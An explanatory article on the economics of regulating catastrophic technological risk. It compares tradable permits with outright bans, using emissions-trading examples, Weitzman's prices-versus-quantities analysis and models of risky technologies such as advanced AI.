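# Tradable permits and outright bans as ways to regulate catastrophic technological risk

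## How does a permit system differ from a ban?

Governments, alone or in groups, can limit a dangerous activity with tradable permits or a ban. Under a permit system, the government sets a total amount of the activity, divides it into permits and lets holders buy and sell them. Under a ban, nobody may carry out the activity, and nobody can buy an exception. Most of the theory and practical experience with both comes from pollution control, where governments have used them for decades. Some researchers now propose one or the other for technologies that could cause a catastrophe, such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

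### Catastrophic risk

*Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) applies the term "catastrophic risk" to hazards that kill large numbers of people or cause enormous property damage, including hurricanes, oil spills and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. A narrower definition is more useful for choosing between permits and bans. In this sense, a catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that nobody can repair it or compensate for it, such as mass death or the collapse of a society. An oil spill falls outside this definition if the polluter can restore the coast and pay the people who lost income.

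Payment after the event can replace lost earnings or a ruined house, but no sum can compensate a person for being killed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser still value preventing one expected death at about $9 million, based on decisions in other fields. At that value, removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people would be worth about $9 billion. They argue that when money cannot repair the harm, policy should focus on deterring whoever creates the risk.

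The party at fault may also be unable to pay. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so losses beyond that point have little influence on how careful it is. The law may also limit liability to far less than the losses. When Viscusi and Zeckhauser wrote, American law capped a firm's liability for an oil spill at $75 million unless the firm had been grossly negligent or reckless, while BP had set up a $20 billion fund after its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Catastrophic losses tend to have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme events are much more likely than under a bell curve, so a large share of the expected loss lies in the range that no firm can cover.

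These arguments support acting before a catastrophe, which permits and bans both do, so they do not by themselves favour a ban. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think that banning deepwater drilling, for example, would often be undesirable even though it would remove a source of catastrophe.

### How a permit system works

A cap limits the total amount of an activity that all permit holders together may carry out in a period. A permit is a transferable right to carry out one unit of that activity. Many laws call a permit an "allowance", including the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), which set up the EU Emissions Trading System. One allowance in that system covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect.

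Once the government has set the cap, it can auction the permits or give them away, usually to firms that already carry out the activity. The amended EU directive sets the auctioned share at 57 per cent from 2021. Industrial firms receive free allowances according to benchmarks, which start from the average performance of the most efficient tenth of installations in a sector. Firms then trade allowances with each other. By 30 September each year, every operator must surrender allowances equal to its emissions in the previous calendar year, and the authorities cancel them so that nobody can use them twice. An operator may sell any leftover allowances or keep them for later, because allowances issued since 2013 do not expire.

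How permits are distributed determines who pays and who profits, but not necessarily who ends up emitting. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) explains that, under certain conditions, trading leads to the same final holdings of permits at the lowest total cost, whatever the initial allocation. The method of distribution can still affect the wider economy. *Are All Market-Based Environmental Regulations Equal?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports research in which free permits cost the economy much more than emissions taxes, because a government can use tax revenue to cut other taxes that discourage employment. Auctioning permits also raises revenue, so this objection applies to free allocation rather than to permits in general.

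### Bans, moratoria and threshold bans

A ban forbids an activity for everyone. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when some condition is met, such as the completion of a safety review. A threshold ban forbids the activity only above a stated size or capability and leaves anything below that level lawful.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how states might pause the development of advanced AI, combines the last two. It proposes defining the threshold for a pause in terms of compute, the number of computing operations used to train a system. It argues that nobody can yet measure the risk of a catastrophic AI failure directly, but compute can be counted and every developer of the most advanced models needs it. The white paper concedes that better algorithms will reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so regulators would have to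 be able to revise the threshold quickly.

A numerical threshold in a law can trigger duties rather than a ban. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit of compute. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer may still train and sell the model, whereas a ban at the same threshold would make training it illegal.

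### An example with two firms

Suppose firms A and B each emit 100 units of a pollutant. Cutting one unit costs A $10 and B $40. The government wants to cut total emissions from 200 units to 100.

If the regulator orders each firm to cut 50 units, A spends $500 and B spends $2,000, a total of $2,500. If it instead gives each firm 50 permits and allows trade, A can cut all 100 of its units for $1,000 and sell its 50 permits to B, which then holds 100 permits and cuts nothing. Emissions are again 100 units, but the cuts cost $1,000 in total.

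Any permit price between $10 and $40 leaves both firms better off than the order would. At $25, B pays A $1,250 and saves the $2,000 it would have spent on its own cuts. A spends $1,000, receives $1,250 and ends up $250 ahead, whereas the order would have cost it $500. The $1,250 does not count towards the total cost, because it only moves money from one firm to the other. The result does not depend on who receives the permits first. If the government auctioned all 100 permits, B would outbid A for every one, and A would again do all the cutting.

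A ban requires both firms to cut everything. That costs A $1,000 and B $4,000, or $5,000 together, and leaves nothing to trade. The gain from trade is largest at the halfway point and shrinks to nothing as the limit approaches zero:

| Total emissions allowed | Cost if both firms cut equally | Cost with trading | Saving from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $1,250 | $500 | $750 |
| 100 | $2,500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
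| 50 | $3,750 | $3,000 | $750 |
| 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

The usual economic argument for permits is that they reach a target more cheaply than uniform orders, and it therefore does not apply when the target is zero. The dispute is about whether zero is the right target. In the example, the first half of the reduction costs $1,000 with trading and the second half costs $4,000, so the harm from the last 100 units has to be large to justify a ban. The example also assumes that a unit from A does as much damage as a unit from B. If the damage differed, moving permits from one firm to the other could raise the total harm without changing total emissions.

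### Is a ban just a cap of zero?

A ban is arithmetically the same as a permit system that issues no permits. Neither allows any emissions, so the last row of the table is the same under both. The two differ in law and in administration.

A permit system and a ban differ first in what an inspector has to measure. Under a cap, the regulator must know exactly how much each firm emitted and how many permits it holds, while under a ban the regulator only has to show that a firm emitted at all. Even after a cap falls to zero, a firm may still emit lawfully using permits saved from earlier years if old permits remain valid, as they do in the European Union. The regulator then has to keep measuring emissions and checking accounts until no saved permits are left.

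Permit systems and bans also define a violation differently. In a permit system, the offence is having too few permits on the day they must be surrendered. A European factory that emits a tonne on 1 January has almost 21 months to find an allowance for it, and a factory that misses the deadline pays a penalty and makes up the shortage the following year. Under a ban, the offence is the act itself, and the offender cannot make up for it by buying something later. The delay does little harm for carbon dioxide, because a tonne saved next year offsets a tonne emitted this year. The same delay would be a serious defect in a rule about an activity where one unlicensed experiment could start an epidemic.

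Finally, the same act has a different legal status under each system. A firm that emits a tonne and surrenders a permit has exercised a right, even if the tonne did some damage. Under a ban, the firm breaks the law by emitting that tonne, and any fine is a punishment rather than the price of a service.

### Mixed forms

Many actual and proposed rules combine tradable permits with a ban. Some lower the cap to zero, so firms trade a shrinking number of permits until none are left. American regulators allowed this kind of trading in lead for petrol and in ozone-depleting chemicals before they prohibited most uses of both.

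The EU carbon market was heading the same way. Its cap falls each year by a percentage of a fixed baseline, the average annual quantity of allowances in 2008–2012, with some later adjustments. A constant percentage of that baseline removes the same tonnage every year and eventually brings the cap to zero, whereas a constant percentage of the previous year's cap never would. The yearly reduction is 4.3 per cent from 2024 and 4.4 per cent from 2028. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), keeping to that rate after 2030 would bring the cap to zero around 2040.

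In July 2026 the Commission proposed to slow the decline to 3.7 per cent for 2031–2035 and 1.7 per cent for 2036–2040, so that member states would still issue allowances in the 2040s. It argued that the existing rate was unrealistic and went further than EU climate law requires. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise meant to shield industry from rising carbon costs. Environmental groups criticised its concessions on free allowances and international credits. Legislators can postpone a ban too, but moving the end date of a falling cap takes only a change to a percentage, and firms that hold or receive permits have a financial interest in the change.

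Another combination is a ban above a threshold with trading below it. Suppose that in the two-firm example the government caps total emissions at 100 units and also forbids either firm to emit more than 80. B can no longer buy enough permits to emit 100 units. The cheapest lawful outcome is for B to emit 80 units and A to emit 20, which costs each firm $800, or $1,600 in total. That is $600 more than the same overall cut would cost without the threshold. A regulator might accept the extra cost if a large concentration of emissions in one place is more dangerous than the same amount spread out.

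The line between a permit system and a ban can also be geographic. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap their total production of robots and compute. Companies inside the zones would buy permits at auction and could trade them freely, while outside the zones the rule amounts to a ban.

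### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Permit systems and bans both depend on three tasks that are easily confused. One is monitoring, which means measuring what the regulated parties do. In 1990, environmental advocates insisted that emissions be measured continuously in the American market for sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. According to an article in the magazine Choices (2005), this was expensive but helped to build confidence in the market.

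Verification means establishing, to another state's satisfaction, that an agreement is being kept. EU law uses the word more loosely, for the independent check of a firm's own emissions report. A firm whose report has not passed by 31 March cannot transfer allowances until it does. This check may satisfy the firm's own government but not a rival state, particularly if the rival suspects the government of helping the firm cheat.

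Enforcement means detecting violations and stopping or punishing them. The basic EU penalty is €100 for each tonne emitted without an allowance, and it rises with consumer prices. A firm that pays it must still surrender the missing allowance. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) gave a market price of €78.58 a tonne on 17 July 2026. At that price, a tonne without an allowance costs a firm at least €178.58, more than twice the cost of complying on time. The American sulphur dioxide penalty of $2,000 a ton was stiffer, at more than ten times the cost of cutting another ton, and Choices credits it with a very high rate of compliance.

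The EU system also allows bans on firms that keep breaking the rules despite fines. The Commission can impose an operating ban on an airline after other measures have failed, and member states can close their ports to the ships of a company that has not surrendered enough allowances for two or more consecutive periods. These bans apply only to the offending firm, and the activity remains legal for everyone else.

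### Taxes, liability and licences

Taxes, liability and licences resemble permits. A tax sets the price of each unit and lets the total vary, while a permit system does the reverse. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards, so it deters only up to the value of what they own. A licence allows a particular operator to carry out an activity on stated conditions, but does not by itself limit the total across all operators.

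EU law's terms can be misleading here, because its "greenhouse gas emissions permit" is a licence that the authorities issue to the operator of an installation and update when the operator changes. Firms trade allowances instead.

Governments can also use several of these instruments at once. Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose making a firm in a hazardous industry strictly liable for all the damage it causes, requiring proof that it could pay for most accidents, and taxing it in advance for the expected harm beyond its means. Setting the tax requires estimating the probability and size of accidents that have never happened, which they admit the government may be poorly equipped to do. They suggest asking insurers or rival firms to bid for a small share of the excess risk, say 5 per cent, and basing the tax on the lowest bid.

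## When does economic theory favour a ban?

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) derived economists' standard rule for choosing between a tax, which fixes a price, and a cap, which fixes a quantity. Under this rule, a regulator who fears that harm will rise sharply past some threshold should prefer a cap to a tax. The rule does not show that the cap should be zero, so a ban needs a further argument.

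### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

In Weitzman's model, cleaning up q units of pollution costs C(q) and brings benefits B(q). Each extra unit costs more than the one before and brings less benefit, so the best amount is where the cost of one more unit equals its benefit. A regulator who knew both curves could get the same result by ordering that amount or by setting the matching price. The choice matters because the regulator has to commit to an amount or a price before knowing what clean-up will cost.

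If costs turn out higher than expected, firms facing a fixed price clean up less. Firms facing a fixed quantity clean up the same amount and spend more. Neither outcome is ideal in hindsight, and Weitzman calculated which one is closer on average. He wrote the expected advantage of a price over a quantity as Δ:

Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

σ² is the variance of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, and it measures how far off the regulator's cost estimate is likely to be. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises and is positive. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit is worth less. The sign of Δ therefore depends only on B″ + C″. A price is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and a quantity is better if it is less steep. Uncertainty about benefits does not affect the comparison, because it does equal damage under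 both rules, unless costs tend to be high when clean-up is most valuable. In that case the comparison shifts towards a quantity, because a price would lead firms to clean up less when it matters most.

Suppose the regulator aims for 100 units of clean-up, where marginal cost and marginal benefit are both expected to be $50. Marginal cost rises by $1 with each unit, and the whole marginal cost curve could be $10 higher or $10 lower than expected, with equal chances. With a price of $50 a unit, firms clean up 90 units if costs are high and 110 if they are low. If marginal benefit falls by $0.20 with each unit, the price is better than the fixed quantity by $40 on average, because firms save more in costs than society loses in benefits. If marginal benefit falls by $3 with each unit, the fixed quantity is better by $100 on average.

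The marginal benefit curve is very steep near a danger point. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that would end in disaster with fewer than a certain number of flights. In such cases B″ is a large negative number and so is Δ. He also noticed that prices can go disastrously wrong more often than quantities can. The advantage of quantities grows without limit if the marginal benefit curve is very steep or the marginal cost curve is nearly flat, whereas the advantage of prices does so only under a narrow combination of conditions.

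The rule can also apply when states regulate a shared danger separately. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that each jurisdiction should still compare the slopes of its own two curves if its uncertainties are independent of the others'.

In the 1974 model, a "quantity" is an order to each producer. A permit system proposed by the economist J. H. Dales, which fixes total pollution and lets a market divide it, is recommended in a footnote as better in theory. The argument from danger points therefore supports a cap, with or without trading.

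### When the best quantity is zero

Weitzman's derivation assumes that the best quantity is somewhere between nothing and everything. A ban is right only when the best quantity of the dangerous activity is zero, which is an example of what economists call a corner solution. This requires the first unit's expected harm, the probability of catastrophe times the size of the loss, to exceed its benefit. If that holds and later units are no more valuable and no less dangerous than the first, the best quantity is zero.

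An activity with a danger point does not usually meet this condition. If harm is negligible up to some level and then rises sharply, the first unit is safe and worth having, so the regulator should set the cap a little below that level. A ban suits an activity that is dangerous even in small amounts.

Take a single activity worth $10 billion that could cause a loss of $100 trillion:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss | Better rule |
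|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | −$90 billion | Ban |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $0 | Either |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $9 billion | Permit |

The loss and the benefit are the same in every row, so the answer depends entirely on the probability, which differs by a factor of 100 between the top and bottom rows. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) reports that surveyed forecasts of extreme risks from AI also differ by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A regulator who cannot estimate the probability more precisely than that cannot tell from this calculation whether to ban the activity.

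A tax could produce the same outcome as a ban in the top row. If the government charged $100 billion for an activity worth $10 billion, nobody would buy the right to do it. Unlike a tax, a ban still works if a firm wildly overestimates its profits.

The test on the first unit can mislead when that unit creates most of the danger, for instance because nobody can unlearn the result of an experiment. Suppose the first experiment creates $20 billion of expected harm, later ones add none, and each is worth $3 billion. One experiment then produces a net loss of $17 billion, but ten produce a net gain of $10 billion. The regulator should either forbid the experiments or allow many. A cap of one or two would be the worst choice, since society would bear all of the risk for little benefit.

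### How much trading saves

Even where some of the activity should continue, trading permits may not be worth the trouble. In the two-firm example, with costs of $10 and $40 a unit, trading saved $1,500 out of $2,500. If the costs were $24 and $26, equal cuts would still cost $2,500, but trading would save only $100, and if both costs were $25, it would save nothing.

Weitzman's extension of his model to many producers generalises this point. He uses ρ for the correlation between different firms' marginal costs and expects it to be close to 1 when firms are much alike and use similar technology. For n firms of the same kind under a fixed total, his assumptions imply that the expected saving per firm from trade is proportional to (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n). A single firm saves nothing. With two firms, each saves half as much as it would in a very large market, and with ten, each saves 90 per cent as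 much. If the correlation is 0.9, the saving is a tenth of what it would be with independent costs, however many firms there are. There is therefore little to gain from trade when a few similar companies develop a technology with similar methods. A company with a large share of the permits could also withhold them to hamper a rival.

Trading can even do harm if a unit of activity in one place is not a perfect substitute for a unit elsewhere. Suppose two lakes can each absorb a certain amount of waste. If a firm on one lake buys permits from a firm on the other, it may ruin its own lake even though total waste stays the same. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's comparison to such cases and finds that fixed limits for each source can beat tradable ones, even if the regulator adjusts the exchange rate between permits. Tradable limits are never the most efficient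 choice when the benefit of cleaning up one lake does not depend on how clean the other is.

### Fat-tailed catastrophe

The $100 trillion example gives the loss a specific value. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that nobody can set an upper limit on the losses from some dangers, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't work in those cases.

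His argument supposes that future consumption follows a bell curve, but that economists have to estimate its spread from a finite number of observations. Once they allow for the possibility that the true spread is larger than their estimate, the distribution has fatter tails. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its scale, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to people in the disaster rises exponentially with the scale, because they have so little left.

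Suppose the probability falls with the fourth power of the scale. At scale 10, the probability is 1 in 10,000 and the exponential term is about 22,000, so their product is 2.2. At scale 20, the probability is 1 in 160,000, but the product is about 3,000. Adding up these products over ever larger disasters gives an infinite total, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem". It implies that society would give up an unlimited amount today for one extra guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

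To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation in effect dies. He tied this minimum to a figure modelled on the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying. He put the figure for an individual at roughly 100 times annual consumption and thought the figure for civilisation could be much higher. Nobody knows the figure for civilisation to within a factor of ten, and the recommended sacrifice depends heavily on it. With a standard degree of risk aversion, people would give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of the end of civilisation if the figure is 1,000 times annual consumption, but 33 per cent if it is 100 times.

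Applied literally, the theorem would support a ban on almost anything. If the expected loss is unlimited whenever the chance of catastrophe is above zero, even the first unit of any such activity has an expected harm greater than its benefit, which is the condition for a corner solution. Weitzman asked whether this reasoning would "freeze all progress" and said he did not know the full answer. He proposed judging each danger by how much people know about it. Asteroids worried him less than climate change because astronomers know roughly how often large ones strike. He also thought disaster from genetically modified crops much less likely, since countless mutations had already arisen in nature and wild plants had out-competed the mutants. He mentioned runaway computer systems and nanotechnology as other possible cases for the theorem but did not analyse them.

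The remedies for a catastrophe may also have fat tails. Weitzman's examples for climate change are nuclear power and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. A ban has the same problem if the technology might have prevented some other disaster. If the expected loss is infinite both with and without the ban, comparing the two can't show which is better. The theorem also leaves out the cost of reducing the risk.

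The economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the conditions the theorem requires are limited and exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman conceded in his own paper that the infinite result disappears if economists begin with good reason to think very large spreads extremely unlikely. But he argued that the finite result would still depend on whatever assumption had replaced the infinity. In a later exchange with Nordhaus and others, Weitzman (2011) said he was more attached to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

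Dethier, reviewing the dispute, argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities a government should consider. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to drop extreme outcomes from the calculation merely because their probabilities are small and vague. But it offers little support for a ban, because it applies equally to the many activities that might conceivably end in disaster.

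### Models of risky new technology

Recent models treat the choice as one of timing, since a government can forbid a technology now and allow it later. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to the technology's capability by then. A disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one.

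In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. Their example assumes a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years before a disaster becomes apparent, a 50 per cent chance that a sector cannot switch back, and damage ranging from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60.

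Faster progress justifies slower adoption here because it also increases the eventual damage. A short delay sacrifices little compared with the large future benefits, while a disaster would destroy much more. This holds only if the damage exceeds the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

With the same numbers, the adoption rule implies that no sector should adopt the technology for about the first 18 years at the slower rate of improvement, or about the first 9 at the faster one. The best policy therefore starts as a moratorium, partly because the example assumes that the new technology is initially no better than the old one, so nothing is lost by waiting at first.

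Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, would fully correct this. In a sector where the ignored damage is twice the output, their formula gives an initial tax of about 71 per cent of output at the slower rate of improvement and five times output at the faster one. No firm would pay the higher tax, so it would act as a ban until the risk looked smaller.

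Setting a separate tax for every sector takes a great deal of information. A uniform tax delays all firms but, unlike a ban, cannot change the order in which they adopt the technology. Suppose AI-generated disinformation is profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would still let these companies adopt AI before a safer industry with less to gain. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors, while leaving other sectors free to choose. They prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation, and that combining it with a uniform tax is better still.

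Koh and Sanguanmoo study a different problem, in which the developer learns about the danger privately. The regulator does not know what, if anything, the developer will discover, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case outcome. In their model, the developer always wants to take the research further than the regulator does, and nobody can undo the research. The best rule is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard quota on how far the research may go.

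The fee does not rise with the amount of research, so it gives the developer no reason to stop early or late. If the developer gets bad news and stops, the regulator would have wanted to stop too. The quota deals with a developer who is just optimistic enough to keep going. Suppose the developer gains 1 from each step if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful, and a harmful technology also does society further damage equal to 0.01 times the square of the number of steps. A developer who is 51 per cent sure of safety expects to gain from every step and never stops. Society's expected loss is 47 by step 100 and 4,880 by step 1,000. A tax of 0.5 per step only raises the confidence the developer needs to 75 per cent. A developer more confident than that still continues without limit, and the loss eventually exceeds any benefit and tax revenue. A tax that rises steeply enough would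 also stop the developer, and a quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

This argument also supports a cap, but it covers only one developer, so it does not support trading. The quota can be zero if the combined expected benefit to developer and regulator falls from the first step, which is the corner solution again. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not want to stop progress permanently. They show that when the regulator is also learning, the quota should move with the regulator's own beliefs, and not merely because the developer claims to have become more confident.

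Gans's model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, by contrast, favours liability after the event over advance restrictions in many situations, depending on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefit. The case for liability is least convincing for catastrophes because, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser pointed out, a firm cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Koh and Sanguanmoo give the same reason for relying on advance rules.

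### What a ban gives up

The most obvious cost of a ban is the lost benefit. In the table above, mistakenly banning the technology when the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 would lose $9 billion. Mistakenly allowing it when the chance is 1 in 1,000 has an expected cost of $90 billion, ten times as much. A ban is still the wrong choice if the 1 in 1,000 figure is less than about one-tenth as likely to be correct as the 1 in 100,000 figure.

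How much benefit people should give up also depends on how much they value becoming richer. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however rich they are. They cite a model by the economist Chad Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. In that model, whether to use AI depends on how risk-averse people are and on whether the wellbeing they can get from consumption has an upper limit. If extra wealth soon adds little to wellbeing, even rapid growth is a poor reason to risk everyone's life.

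A ban may also prevent people from finding out whether it was necessary. Suppose an activity would bring $10 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, and the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average expected loss is $50.5 billion, so a regulator who must decide at once should ban the activity. If a harmless test could reveal the true chance, the regulator would permit the activity half the time, for a net gain of $9 billion, so the test would be worth up to $4.5 billion. A small trial that revealed the same information at 1 per cent of the full danger would still be worthwhile, since its expected cost would be about $0.5 billion. At 10 per cent of the danger, the expected cost would be about $5 billion, more than the information is worth. A threshold ban could allow the smaller trial, which a complete ban would forbid.

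Two economic models make opposite assumptions about how people learn whether a technology is dangerous. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn over time regardless of how many sectors use the technology, so a moratorium reduces output but doesn't slow learning. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's basic model, people learn only as development proceeds, so under a complete ban the government would never get new evidence for lifting it.

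The case for a temporary ban is strongest when researchers can study the danger without creating it, for example by developing theory or testing less powerful systems. Delay also helps because a government can usually lift a ban later but cannot reverse a catastrophe or make people forget how to build a weapon.

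## Can a chance of catastrophe be turned into a tradable unit?

Carbon permits are interchangeable because a tonne from one factory does the same damage as a tonne from another. A market in catastrophic risk would need an interchangeable unit of probability. Such a unit is easy to define for risks that are accurately known and independent, but catastrophic risks are often neither. Many permit proposals therefore count something measurable, such as computing operations. Regulators of spacecraft and pathogen research, however, have tried to work directly with probabilities of disaster.

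### A unit that adds up

Suppose several projects could each cause a catastrophe, and their risks are independent, so that the outcome of one project gives no information about the others. A project with risk p ends safely with probability 1 − p. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every project ends safely, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

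For ten projects at 1 per cent each, P is 9.6 per cent rather than 10. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, a regulator can define a project's risk units as

u = −ln(1 − p)

The units of independent projects add up exactly, and a total of U units corresponds to a total risk of 1 − e^(−U). A project with a 1 per cent risk needs 0.01005 units, so ten such projects need 0.1005, which corresponds to a total risk of 9.6 per cent. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses the same conversion to turn a reliability target for a whole flight into a maximum failure rate for each input to the software.

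Adding probabilities works well enough for small risks, where the unit is almost identical to the probability, but it fails for large ones. Seven rounds of Russian roulette with a six-chambered gun would add up to a 117 per cent risk of death, which is impossible. In risk units they come to 1.28, or a 72 per cent chance of death.

The same arithmetic applies over time. A government that allowed a 1 per cent risk every year would be accepting a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century.

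### Risks that share a cause

Now suppose that all ten projects rely on the same safety theory. There is a 1 per cent chance that the theory has a flaw that would cause a disaster, and the projects are otherwise safe. Either they all fail or none does, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Each project still has a 1 per cent risk and still needs 0.01005 units. The same permits can therefore stand for very different totals:

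| Relation between the ten risks | Permits held | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All share one flaw | 0.1005 | 1% |
| Five share a flaw, five are independent | 0.1005 | 5.9% |
| All are independent | 0.1005 | 9.6% |
| No two can happen together | 0.1005 | 10% |

Trade can raise or lower the total risk shown in this table. If four of the ten projects that share a flaw sold their permits to four independent projects, the total risk would rise from 1 per cent to 4.9 per cent, even though the number of permits stayed the same.

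The regulator could try to charge each project only for the risk it adds. The first project with the shared flaw adds 1 percentage point and the other nine add nothing. But if the first project closed down, the other nine together would still pose a 1 per cent risk, and one of them would have to buy the permits. The number of permits a firm needed would depend on which other projects were active and the order in which they had started.

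Adding the chances of separate catastrophes gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one occurs, however the catastrophes are related. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring the risks of an AI system, adds risk budgets in this way. It sets maximum risks for the system's datasets, hardware and models, and adds the three to get the total budget. The true total risk may be far below this limit, but it cannot exceed it if the separate figures are right.

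Dependence is more dangerous between safeguards than between projects. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses. If they share a flaw, they may fail together once in 1,000 uses, and the project would then need 1,000 times as many permits.

Engineers cannot easily tell by testing which of these cases they face. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The real rate could be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would still probably not reveal a single joint failure. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often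 than they would have if their failures were independent.

### What one project adds to the danger

A project's risk may also depend on safeguards that its owner does not control. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a dangerous virus, and health authorities have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to contain a leak. The chance of an epidemic is then 1 in 10,000. If the government cuts disease surveillance and the chance of failing to contain a leak rises to 1 in 2, the chance of an epidemic rises to 1 in 2,000. The laboratory would need five times as many permits, although nothing inside it had changed. If its permit requirement stayed the same, the permits would no longer reflect the risk.

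A unit of probability also ignores the size of the catastrophe. A 1 per cent chance of killing a million people would need the same permits as a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Permits could instead count expected deaths, so that a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people would equal a 0.8 per cent chance of killing a million, since both come to 8,000 expected deaths. But human extinction would also prevent all future generations, and there is no agreed way to weigh that loss against the deaths of people now alive. Weitzman could not value civilisation to within a factor of ten, and the permit requirement would be at least as uncertain.

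*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using limits on estimated risk to inform decisions about AI, but notes that regulators would have to decide which disasters to cover, how to weigh harm against benefit, and how much to consider the cost of precautions. In a permit system, every unit would have to reflect those decisions.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the broader objection that harm from AI agents, unlike a bank's losses, has no common unit. A dollar of a bank's capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises, but the effect of safeguards such as human review or a kill switch varies with the circumstances. The paper concludes that risk "cannot be a single number", and that irreversible harm calls for making the dangerous action impossible instead of holding a reserve against it. The lack of a common unit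 matters less to a regulator concerned only with one outcome, such as extinction, because every permit then refers to the same event.

A firm may argue that its project adds little risk because a rival would carry it out anyway. Suppose the project has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival is 90 per cent likely to carry it out if the firm holds back. Holding back then reduces the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points. If the firm needed permits only for that difference, and the rival did the same, the project could go ahead with a tenth of the permits its risk warranted. The regulator should therefore require permits for the whole 1 per cent. The firm has little reason to object if the rival also needs permits, since the cap limits them both. Its argument is much harder to dismiss if the rival is in a country outside the permit system.

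### How many safe trials are enough?

The examples so far assume that somebody knows the probabilities. A regulator can count how often a common accident happens, but if a catastrophe has never happened, the only direct evidence of its probability is the number of times people have carried out the risky activity safely.

If an event has not happened in n trials, the statisticians' "rule of three" puts the upper limit on its probability, p, at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication. This limit is the risk that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of n safe trials in a row. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × u = 3.0, where u is the number of risk units per trial.

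A developer would need about 30,000 trials without a catastrophe to support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, and 3 million to support a claim that it is below 1 in a million. The trials would also have to resemble the real activity closely, which would make them just as dangerous. If the true risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, the 30,000 trials would have a 95 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe.

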